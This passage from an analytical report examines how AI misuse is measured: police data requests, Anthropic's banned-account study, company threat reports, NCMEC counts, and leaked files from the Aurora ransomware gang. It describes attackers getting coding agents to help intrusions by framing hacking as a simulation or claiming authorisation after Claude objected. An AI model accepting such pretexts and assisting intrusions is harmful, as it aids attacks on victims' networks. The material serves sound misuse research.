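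Misuse may not have risen nearly as fast as the requests did. ChatGPT gained users over the period, and more police officers learned that its records existed and how to ask for them. Pfefferkorn had predicted in 2025 that growing awareness would multiply requests, as it had at Google. The counts also don't distinguish between crimes committed with ChatGPT and those where an investigator only wanted to read a suspect's chats, as in the Maine case.

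In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests (83%), 146 of the 224 non-content requests (65%) and one of the ten emergency requests. One request can cover several accounts, and the 62 successful content requests covered 84. About 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one account for every 9.5 million users.

The table excludes reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material, more than 800 times the number of content requests it received. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, several reports can concern the same user or file, so the total is not a count of offenders.

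Comparisons with other companies are hard. Anthropic also publishes a *Government Requests Report* periodically, and promises to tell users about a request unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. It publishes figures for US national-security requests only once a year, after a one-year delay. Google and Microsoft publish much larger totals, but these cover e-mail, storage and other services as well as their chatbots.

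The public can learn the outcome of very few of these requests. OpenAI handed over the contents of 84 accounts in six months, and most of the account holders will never appear in a published affidavit. Some will have pleaded guilty before prosecutors needed to quote their prompts, and others will have done nothing wrong.

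## Abuse records held by AI providers

AI companies take action against many accounts that police never ask about. Their records include people who will never be tried in court and attacks that no victim has noticed. But outsiders see only the case studies and totals that the companies choose to publish, and the companies have an interest in making their safeguards look effective.

### From a flag to a published figure

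Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts relied on staff summaries matched to MITRE ATT&CK. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that automated safeguards and the company's threat-intelligence team found the accounts. The table shows what such a process loses at each stage.

| Stage | What drops out | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Misuse that the software misses, such as requests that look harmless one at a time | Nothing, unless the company publishes its error rates |
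| Human investigation | Flagged accounts that nobody has time to read | Nothing |
| Ban | Whatever the person does next on another service | Very little |
| Written summary | The exact wording, order and number of requests, and any harmless use | Nothing |
| Coding into techniques | Behaviour the catalogue has no code for, and whether each step worked | The catalogue's definitions, which are public |
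| Published report | Cases the company considers too sensitive, too dull or unfinished | The arithmetic, and any websites, posts or malware the report identifies |

Suppose someone sends 400 prompts over six weeks, 350 about an ordinary web-design job and 50 about malware. The summary might spend two paragraphs on the malware and skip the web design. Coding the summary might then reduce it to a list of a dozen techniques. A reader of the published totals can't tell whether the malware ever ran or how many of the prompts were harmless.

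Case studies are easier to check than totals because they mention things outsiders can look for, such as a fake website or a batch of social media posts. To check a total, someone would have to classify the accounts again, and nobody outside Anthropic can do that.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The June 2026 study covers accounts banned during a one-year period. Anthropic chose accounts whose records had enough detail to match against ATT&CK, so the study probably leaves out accounts that staff closed after one or two suspicious requests.

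Guru and colleagues counted 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad stages of an attack. The word "actions" is a little misleading, because the total seems to count each technique once per account. Accounts averaged 16.7 actions, and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, a person who asked for malware every day would add no more to the total than a person who asked once.

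Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. They used AI to write malware in 560 accounts (67.3%) and to disguise files or code in 64.7%. They used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already broken into, in only 54 accounts (6.5%). The people behind the other 778 accounts may have done this without AI, or may never have broken into a network.

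Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together ratings of how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid missing such cases, for example a beginner with no bad intent who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with an attack program that can spread by itself. If this person were rated 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 20 for impact (invented figures), multiplying would give 0, while adding would give 50.

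The score measures how worrying a case looks. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, a limitation that Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Malware that nobody has used can score highly, so a medium-risk account may not have harmed anyone.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they allow that better detection may have contributed. The size of the jump also depends on the cut-off for medium risk. Between a third and just over half of the accounts scored above it, so it must be near the middle of the scores, where a small general rise would push many accounts over it.

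The techniques changed much less, and the median stayed at 16. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. If these are relative changes, an 8.9% rise would take a technique from 30% of accounts to only about 33%. Much of the increase in risk may therefore have come from other parts of the score, but readers can't tell without seeing the parts separately.

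Skill was a poor predictor of risk, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score (1 would be a perfect match), which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. Anthropic also reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and people who used only the chat interface scored about the same as those who used only coding agents.

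Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But this result may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities that carry the most weight in the score. They avoided this problem with skill by removing it from the score before testing it.

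ATT&CK was least informative about the most serious case, the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempted break-in, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. That percentage may understate the human role, since one decision about whether to proceed can matter more than hundreds of commands.

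The campaign received the maximum score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. The difference was the software the attackers had built around Claude Code, which let it run ordinary security-testing tools, choose the next step and carry it out. ATT&CK has no code for letting a model decide which computer to log in to, although it has one for the login itself. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

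### Threat reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI publishes selected cases but not the totals needed to calculate a rate. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven cases, covering scams, covert influence operations and an apparent attempt to approach US officials under false pretences.

In one of the scams, a network probably based in Cambodia lured Indonesian men into a fake dating service. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, including how much they hoped to extract from each man in a final payment. OpenAI writes that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. But its assessment of impact says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time, and that OpenAI can't verify the scammers' claims. A man who chatted and then stopped replying would be a target but not a victim.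 The evidence for another scam, in which the operators posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, is a little better because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about it.

The February report also describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI's records would have included the refusal but no sign that the campaign went ahead.

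OpenAI's later reports have been narrower. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers a single campaign built around a fake think tank. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers two operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian one ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know who was behind the centre, produced much of what it published as original work. Yearly counts of OpenAI's cases by type would therefore measure what the company chose to write about.

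Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses a wider range of evidence, combining records of Gemini use with other research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It describes the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes a criminal developed with AI. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting, long explanations and invented severity rating, but didn't think Gemini was involved.

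In November 2026 Google announced what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers what the flaw was, and writes and launches an attack. The evidence Otto mentions is the attackers' code and victim data on a server they used. Their system combined leading commercial models with models they hosted themselves, so no single AI company's abuse records would have covered the whole attack.

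Whether this was the first depends on how "fully automated" is defined. The Hephaestus toolkit, which Cisco Talos had already described, could also carry out a break-in on its own. Google's claim is easier to defend if the definition requires the system to discover the flaw too. People still built the system and gave it access to the models.

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) discusses AI alongside state hacking and ordinary cybercrime. The latest edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 and compares figures with the previous year. Its conclusions about AI mainly concern speed. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports the company's warning that attackers have gained the advantage over defenders by using AI to make their attacks faster and larger in scale. They do this partly by automating ransomware attacks, according to *Defending against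 AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026).

Google's conclusions changed the most between 2025 and 2026. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later recalled that in January 2025 Google had found attackers using Gemini mostly to work more productively. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported new kinds of malware that used AI while running in real attacks. The AI-developed exploit and the automated attack followed in 2026. OpenAI's changed much less. In October 2025 OpenAI described people adding AI to their existing methods, and in February 2026 it still presented AI as one tool among several.

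These conclusions are compatible because the two companies mostly write about different harms. A better model can make more exploits work, but it can't supply the audience that propaganda needs. In one operation OpenAI studied, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason. Google's May report also fits this explanation, since it describes new hacking abilities but no breakthrough in influence operations.

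People can also reasonably disagree about whether speed is a new ability. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group, used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a large-scale password-collecting campaign in under six hours. Large, well-funded groups could already work at that scale, so it is new only for small groups. More output also doesn't always mean more successful attacks. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

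### What 1.5 million reports counted

US law requires online companies, including AI companies, to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of AI-related reports at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Those totals suggest an explosion in criminal use of AI. But Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, or about 73%, and they concerned possible CSAM in data for training AI models, as NCMEC explains. They contained nothing that police could act on. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives this breakdown:

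| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and prompts | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | Over 3,000 |
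| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | Over 133,000 |

The four rows about what people did with AI add up to about 185,000, or 12% of the total. Reports of people generating or possessing AI-made CSAM come to less than 0.5%. Reports grew 22-fold between 2024 and 2025, or about sixfold excluding Amazon. Even that comparison is rough without a similar breakdown for 2024.

The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form, on which companies ticked one box for anything connected with generative AI. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, points out that this made a report of an old image in training data look the same as a report of a new AI-generated one, and argues that the form needs more detailed options. Techdirt, a technology-policy site, writes that nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. The New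 York Times had originally described all 485,000 of those reports as AI-generated material, and its correction still didn't mention training data.

Amazon's approach to scanning helps explain why it reported so much CSAM. The company said it took a "deliberately cautious approach" to scanning training data and knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, said Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online.

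Although the number of reports greatly overstated the amount of AI-generated CSAM, the companies that submitted them left most of it unlabelled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000.

### Banning a user and telling the police

Companies also have to decide what to do when a user seems likely to hurt someone. Before the deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations and banned the account. According to the province's lawsuit, the company did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

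A ban and a police report require different levels of evidence. A company can close an account because its owner broke the rules, but OpenAI must believe that somebody's life or safety is in danger before it discloses data without a warrant. Many users who write about violence will meet the standard for a ban but not for a police report.

Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year for violent content and ten of them go on to attack someone. If it reported all of them to police, one report in 1,000 would concern a future attacker. If it reported only the 200 accounts its investigators found most worrying, and these included six of the ten attackers, the rate would rise to three in 100. Police could handle 200 reports far more easily than 10,000, but they would not be told about the other four attackers. A lower reporting threshold catches more attackers but also sends police to the homes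 of more people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Amazon's 1.1 million reports are an extreme example of how little a large volume of reports can help investigators.

The shooter's chats alone can't settle whether OpenAI set its threshold for reporting users to police in the wrong place. They may look like an obvious warning now because everyone knows about the shooting. A fair test would be to mix them with the chats of other users banned for similar reasons and ask experienced investigators who don't know the outcomes which users they would have reported. Whether a report would have prevented the shooting also depends on what police would have done.

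Outsiders can't run that test. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The suits may eventually bring the shooter's chats into court, but probably not those of the other banned users.

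### Giving researchers access

Outside researchers could find errors that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish. The researchers who studied the Conti chats reported a measure of agreement between labellers, but Anthropic doesn't, so readers can't tell whether a second team would have matched the same summaries to the same techniques. Outsiders could also settle factual disputes, such as whether OpenAI's models refused to help the attacker in the Mexican case. Researchers with access to several companies' records could follow people who use more than one model.

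The companies also have a conflict of interest, which can bias their reports in either direction. They may play down cases in which their safeguards failed. They may also exaggerate how capable attackers have become, since Google and Microsoft sell security services and all these companies benefit when people think their models are powerful.

The strongest objection to sharing these records is privacy. Automated flags will sometimes pick out innocent people, and the files on guilty ones contain their victims' details, as the Cambodian scammers' reports did. Every extra copy could leak. US privacy law limits what a company may disclose from its users' conversations, and researchers can't lawfully collect CSAM to study it. Companies also worry that if researchers publish which patterns trigger a flag, attackers will learn how to avoid detection.

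These objections are much weaker if researchers work on the company's own systems and take away only results that the company has checked for personal data. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a way to request data from very large online platforms. Anthropic shares some findings. It gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of its own data for an annual report on breaches, and it sends technical indicators to governments and other companies. But receiving Anthropic's analysis is no substitute for checking the accounts directly.

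The objections hardly apply to simple counts. Without compromising anyone's privacy, Anthropic could publish how many accounts it flagged, investigated and banned for cyber misuse during the year, and how many had too little detail for the study. Readers would then know whether the 832 accounts were most of the total or a small fraction.

A small audit by outside researchers would also help. If they reviewed the original records of 100 randomly chosen accounts from the malware group and agreed with Anthropic's label for 90 of them, they could say with 95% confidence that the label was right for roughly 83 to 94% of the group. The audit would not tell them anything about attackers whose accounts Anthropic had never flagged.

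## How a raw log becomes a finding

An audit of 100 accounts would test only whether Anthropic's staff had labelled the records correctly. Researchers working from a log also have to establish where it came from, whether it is genuine and what to count in it, and careful labelling can't correct a mistake in any of these steps.

The case of the Aurora ransomware gang (also written Aur0ra) is a good worked example because two security companies, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, each studied files that one of the gang's attackers had left online. Both companies published on 27 August 2026, but their numbers differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

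### Where the files came from

Researchers first need to record who found the files, where, and who else could have reached them. CloudSEK (2026) describes an attacker's home directory (a Linux user's personal folder) that anyone could open without a password. It held stolen credentials sorted by victim, a history of typed commands, chats with the coding agent Cursor, and the program the gang used to encrypt victims' files. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, reported for Reuters that Gambit had found its files on a server the gang had accidentally exposed, and that some of the chats were still online in July.

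The technical details suggest that Gambit and CloudSEK studied the same attacker. Gurucul's *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation* (2026) reprints Gambit's list of internet addresses and file fingerprints. That list includes six of the eight addresses that CloudSEK published, as well as the fingerprint of the Linux encryptor. Two attackers working for one gang could easily share an encryptor but would be much less likely to share six addresses. Comparing two analyses of the same files can correct misreadings, but agreement between them is not evidence that the files are genuine.

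The sources differ on when the chats took place. Satter dates them from 8 April to 21 May, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) gives 26 May as the end date. CloudSEK's record of the attacker's activity runs from April to July and places the use of Cursor "in the final weeks". If the chats stopped in May, they can't support CloudSEK's conclusion that the attacker was "increasingly leaning" on AI. CloudSEK may have had later sessions, and the files' timestamps would show whether it did.

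### Testing whether they are genuine

The best tests compare a leak with something a forger could not have known or controlled. The researchers who studied the Russian pharmacy programmes could run the ideal test, which was to look for orders they had placed themselves. CloudSEK had to rely on other evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest.

The ransom note inside the encryptor matched Aurora's published note character for character. That is good evidence that the encryptor was Aurora's, but a security researcher might also keep a copy of it. Four of the organisations in the files later appeared on Aurora's leak site, where the gang names victims to pressure them, and the organisational and technical details matched. This is stronger evidence, because anyone forging the files before then would have had to guess which organisations the gang would name.

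For its strongest check, CloudSEK used a key it recovered from the encryptor to access the record of a finished ransom negotiation, which included the payment wallet's address. CloudSEK and the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs then traced the payment and found that it had passed through the same laundering network as at least one other Aurora victim's payment. CloudSEK will not name the victim, so readers can't repeat this check.

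Outsiders can make a weaker check by comparing the chats with the gang's public claims. Satter identified the Louisiana company Bayou Title from the chats, and DeXpose's *Aurora Ransomware Group Targets Bayou Title, Inc* (2026) dates the gang's public claim against the company to 29 April, within the period the chats cover. The match would be stronger if the chats about Bayou Title were also known to predate the claim.

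Sometimes the owner of the data acknowledges the leak, as the administrator of The Gentlemen did. This confirms that someone took the data, but not that a researcher's copy is complete or unaltered.

Even a genuine folder can contain other people's work. Most of the attack code on the Aurora server was public code copied without changes, and several files still carried their original authors' names. An analyst who assumed those names belonged to the attacker would accuse the wrong people.

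### Removing duplicates and choosing a unit

Comparing fingerprints removes exact copies, but revised attempts at the same task are harder to handle. According to Infosecurity Magazine, most of the commands in the Aurora chats failed to achieve their aim the first time, and the attacker and the agent then revised them and tried again. If a log contains ten versions of a failing command, a researcher studying the agent's reliability should keep all ten, while one counting the attacker's tasks should merge them into one.

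Different reports can also count the same victims. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory Aurora Ransomware and AI Assisted Exploitation* describes Gambit's ten targets as "additional" to the more than 20 that CloudSEK found. But Gambit and CloudSEK seem to have studied the same attacker, so most or all of the ten are probably among those CloudSEK found. Gambit also found a second group of eight victims and attributed it, with medium confidence, to an Aurora operator. Adding all three figures gives at least 38 victims, but the true total could be nearer 20.

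After removing duplicates, a researcher has to choose the unit of analysis. Vali Cyber, a security company that profiles the gang, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* (2026) help show how much that choice matters here.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Chat sessions with Cursor's agent | Satter |
| 10 | Organisations against which the attacker used the agent | Infosecurity Magazine |
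| At least 7 | Companies that the attackers broke into with the agent's help | Satter |
| More than 20 | Organisations this attacker compromised, with or without AI | CloudSEK |
| 17 | Those where the attacker could control the network's accounts or work on a machine directly | CloudSEK |
| 9 | Countries of the victims that CloudSEK could identify | CloudSEK |
| 4 | This attacker's victims on the gang's leak site | CloudSEK |
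| 33 | All victims claimed by the gang as of 2 September | Vali Cyber |
| 1 | The whole operation, as a single incident | AI Incident Database |

These numbers don't contradict each other. Reuters could name six of its seven companies, and its count is not evidence for or against the other three of Gambit's ten. CloudSEK's total depends on a broad definition of "compromised". For some organisations, CloudSEK lists only that the attacker had confirmed a stolen password worked, which helps explain why the total falls to 17 under a stricter definition.

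The four victims on the leak site may not include companies that paid promptly because, as Satter explains, a listing typically means that the gang tried to get a ransom and failed. CloudSEK calculates that about one in five of this attacker's victims reached the site. Multiplying the gang's 33 claims by five would suggest about 165 victims, but other attackers working for Aurora may have had more or less success at collecting ransoms. The 33 is also uncertain, since it-daily's *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* counts 31, and Vali Cyber warns that such claims miss some intrusions and don't confirm the impact.

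The best way to judge how widely the attacker used AI is to compare the ten targets with the total of more than 20 organisations. If all ten belong to that total, the attacker used the agent against at most 48% of the organisations. The count of 28 sessions doesn't measure this share, because an attacker may need one session for an easy network and a dozen for a difficult one.

### Coding by people

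Coding here means giving each item a label from a written list, such as "misuse", "harmless" or "can't tell". Usually two people try the rules for applying these labels on a small sample, discuss where they disagreed and revise the rules. They then label a fresh sample separately to see how often they agree.

The raw percentage of agreement can flatter them. If nearly all chats are harmless, two people who label at random but rarely choose "misuse" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

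κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the two people agreed on, and p_e is the share they would have agreed on by chance, given how often each person used each label.

Suppose two people label 100 chats. Both call the same five misuse and the same 85 harmless. Each also calls five chats misuse that the other calls harmless. They agree on 90 chats, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each used "misuse" for 10% of chats and "harmless" for 90%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is much lower than 0.90 because they agreed on only five of the 15 chats that at least one of them called misuse.

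Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If half the chats had been misuse, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.80. A study should therefore publish the full table of labels as well as the score.

High agreement between labelers doesn't make their labels right, because they can share the same mistake. Two people who treat every password-guessing command as a crime will both wrongly label a professional security tester as a criminal.

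### Coding by language models

People can't read everything in a large leak, so SpyCloud had a language model go through the Black Basta chats. SpyCloud's instructions specified the information to extract, the format to use and the rules to follow, partly to keep the model from misreading ambiguous messages. SpyCloud ran the model over the chats several times, asking about different subjects. For some subjects, such as the group's contacts with government agencies, only a handful of messages remained.

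An analyst can check the few messages the model keeps. The messages it discards are a bigger problem, because nobody looks at them again. Several runs on different subjects also don't show how consistent the model is on any one subject. SpyCloud reports no comparison with human labels. A simple test would be to have people label a random sample of days without seeing the model's answers, then calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between their labels and the model's.

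Models can make some mistakes consistently. An attacker may fill a chat with assurances that the work is only a test, and a model that labels the chat later may classify the work as a test. Running the model again would probably produce the same wrong label.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When misuse is rare, even a classifier that seems very accurate can flag more harmless chats than misuse. If 1,000 of a million chats (0.1%) are misuse, a classifier that catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless chats (its false-positive rate) will flag 900 chats that are misuse and 9,990 that are harmless.

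| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct, even though the classifier gives the correct answer for 99% of all chats. A classifier that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be correct for 99.9% of them.

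A researcher who reported the share of flagged chats as the rate of misuse would say 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate. The standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In this example that gives exactly 0.1%. But the correction needs a very precise false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 0.9% and the researcher assumed 1%, the same number of flags would mean that 0.21% of chats were misuse, more than double the estimate. Measuring a rate near 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless chats.

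Having people read a random sample of the flagged chats usually takes less work. In a sample of 500, they would find about 41 real cases, enough for a rough estimate of how many flags are right. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder, because a reader would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged chats to expect to find one.

The same classifier would work well on an attacker's own files. If half of 1,000 recovered sessions were misuse, it would raise 450 correct flags and five false ones. A company that tests the classifier on known criminals' sessions and then runs it on all its customers' sessions should expect a far larger share of its flags to be false.

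### Judgements that the text can't settle

Professional testers and criminals both tell AI agents that they have permission. The Aurora attacker described the hacking as part of a simulation. The ransomware and real companies' credentials in the same folder show that this was false, but someone who had only the chats might have taken them for a paid test. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes another case that Gambit studied, in which the attacker claimed authorisation only after Claude objected that there was no sign of any. The timing makes the claim less believable, though a careless professional might do the same.

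Bug hunters and criminals leave similar logs, so it is better to label the technique and the evidence of permission separately, with "can't tell" as an option for permission. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions are clearly criminal, 35 are clearly authorised and 25 are uncertain. The criminal share is then between 40% and 65%. Dropping the uncertain sessions would give a single figure, 53%, but that is accurate only if the uncertain sessions divide in the same way as the others.

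CloudSEK has high confidence that the Aurora attacker spoke Russian. The notes, attack plans and software documentation were all in Russian, and the target lists left out countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. These pieces of evidence are not all independent, because Cursor may have drafted the plans and an AI agent usually replies in the user's language. The handwritten notes are therefore stronger evidence than the polished plans. None of this establishes how many people were involved. CloudSEK refers to one operator, while Satter allows for "one or more".

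Trend Micro found strikingly similar methods in two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. It tracks them separately because one group of attackers seemed to speak Portuguese and the other Spanish. The two groups could still be colleagues, or they could be strangers who asked similar AI models for help and got similar advice. The second possibility would make shared methods weaker evidence of a shared identity than they were before AI.

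A coder must also separate whether AI was used from how much it contributed. In the Aurora case, the attacker gave the agent stolen credentials or an existing route into each network, so the agent may not have helped with the first break-in. It then scanned networks, checked what stolen accounts could do and tried to gain more control. Some attempts eventually worked, and others produced only a report of what had failed. The model's safeguards blocked a few requests, but the model mostly complied. Vali Cyber concludes that the attacker still controlled access, decisions and the release of the ransomware.

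For each victim, a researcher could record separately whether the agent was present, whether it completed a task, and whether the attack depended on that task. A single "AI used" label would hide these differences. Judging whether the attack depended on the task requires the history of typed commands as well as the chats. If the attacker had already gained control another way, the agent's success made little difference.

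### Checking against outside records

Victims can confirm that an attack happened and what they lost. CloudSEK began notifying victims or their national cybersecurity agencies before it published, and Reuters asked the six companies it had identified for comment, but none replied. Silence is very weak evidence for or against an attack, because a company dealing with extortion has good reasons not to talk.

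A victim's network records can provide a more detailed check. The Aurora attacker sent everything through rented servers, so a victim would see the servers' addresses instead of the attacker's own. A victim could search its records for the published addresses at the times in the command history, and a match could confirm that a particular session had reached its network. The absence of a match would be weaker evidence, since many companies delete such records after a few months.

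Payment records need similar care. In the Conti study, researchers found ransoms partly by looking for payments split in round percentages. CloudSEK lists splits of 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60 for Aurora, and an informant said the gang negotiated each separately. A search for round percentages would have missed at least two of the four.

Cursor and Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model ran the agent, could check the chats and probably say whether the 28 sessions were complete and whether the same account had others. Neither company responded to Reuters.

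### "30, 40, 50 percent faster"

The best-known claim about AI's contribution to the Aurora attacks came from Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, who told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let the attackers skip manual work. Sela made this estimate after reading the chats, without a comparison group. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had helped with the break-ins.

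The phrase has two meanings. Someone who works 50% faster finishes a ten-hour job in 6.7 hours, while someone who needs 50% less time finishes in five. Across Sela's whole range, the job could take from five to 7.7 hours.

The time saved also depends on which part of the attack became faster. The agent worked on networks that the attacker could already enter, and somebody still had to obtain that access, steal the data and negotiate. If the agent's kind of work took four days of a ten-day attack, halving it would shorten the attack by only 20%. Any time spent repairing failed commands would reduce that saving.

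The server may hold the data for a better estimate. CloudSEK found that the attacker explored each network in the same order and named the output files the same way, so a researcher could use the timestamps to compare how long the same steps took with and without Cursor. With only about 20 victims, the comparison would be rough. It would also be biased if practice made the later attacks quicker anyway, or if the attacker used the agent mainly on difficult networks, which would make AI look slower than it was.

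Gambit's commercial interest in publicity is a reason for caution here too, but the company also reported that most of the agent's commands failed at first, which doesn't exaggerate the danger. Sela's figure is best treated as an informed guess about one attacker using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model than those available when the study appeared.

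## How the samples mislead

Gambit Security and CloudSEK could study the Aurora attacker only because the attacker had left files on an open server. Attackers who secure their servers never appear in such studies, and they may use AI quite differently. This is selection bias, the error that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. Collecting more files in the same way doesn't reduce it.

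### The selection formula

Suppose there are several types of misuse. Type k makes up a share p_k of all cases, and each case of that type has a chance s_k of entering the sample. Its expected share of the sample is then roughly:

observed share of type k = p_k·s_k / Σ p_j·s_j

The denominator adds up the same product for every type. If all types have the same chance of entering the sample, the chances cancel out and the observed share equals the true one. A low chance of catching anyone therefore doesn't distort the observed share, as long as it is equally low for every type.

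If researchers are more likely to find the logs of careless attackers than of careful ones, their sample will understate the share of careful attackers, and a larger sample won't correct this. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 of 1,000 attackers are careless and 100 are careful, and that researchers find the logs of 2% of the careless ones and 0.2% of the careful ones. They can expect to find 18 careless attackers and 0.2 careful ones, so careful attackers would seem to make up about 1% of the population instead of 10%. About four times out of five, the researchers would find no careful attackers. If the population were ten times larger, they could expect to find 180 careless attackers and two careful ones, which is still about 1%.

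If the researchers knew that careless attackers were ten times as likely as careful ones to be in the sample, they could correct the figure by counting each careful attacker ten times, which would give 10%. They almost never know this ratio, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to produce a result if there were no real difference, and then judge whether that is believable.

### Could better detection explain Anthropic's rise?

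Guru and colleagues report that, among the 832 banned accounts Anthropic studied, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts therefore rose from 0.504 to 1.278, a factor of about 2.5. If attackers had not changed, the chance of capturing a higher-risk account, relative to a lower-risk one, would have had to grow by the same factor.

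That would be a very large improvement for a single change in detection. If Anthropic had captured 20% of higher-risk accounts in the first period, it would have needed to capture 52% in the second, while capturing the same share of lower-risk accounts as before. If it had started above 39%, even capturing every higher-risk account would not have been enough unless it also captured a smaller share of lower-risk accounts.

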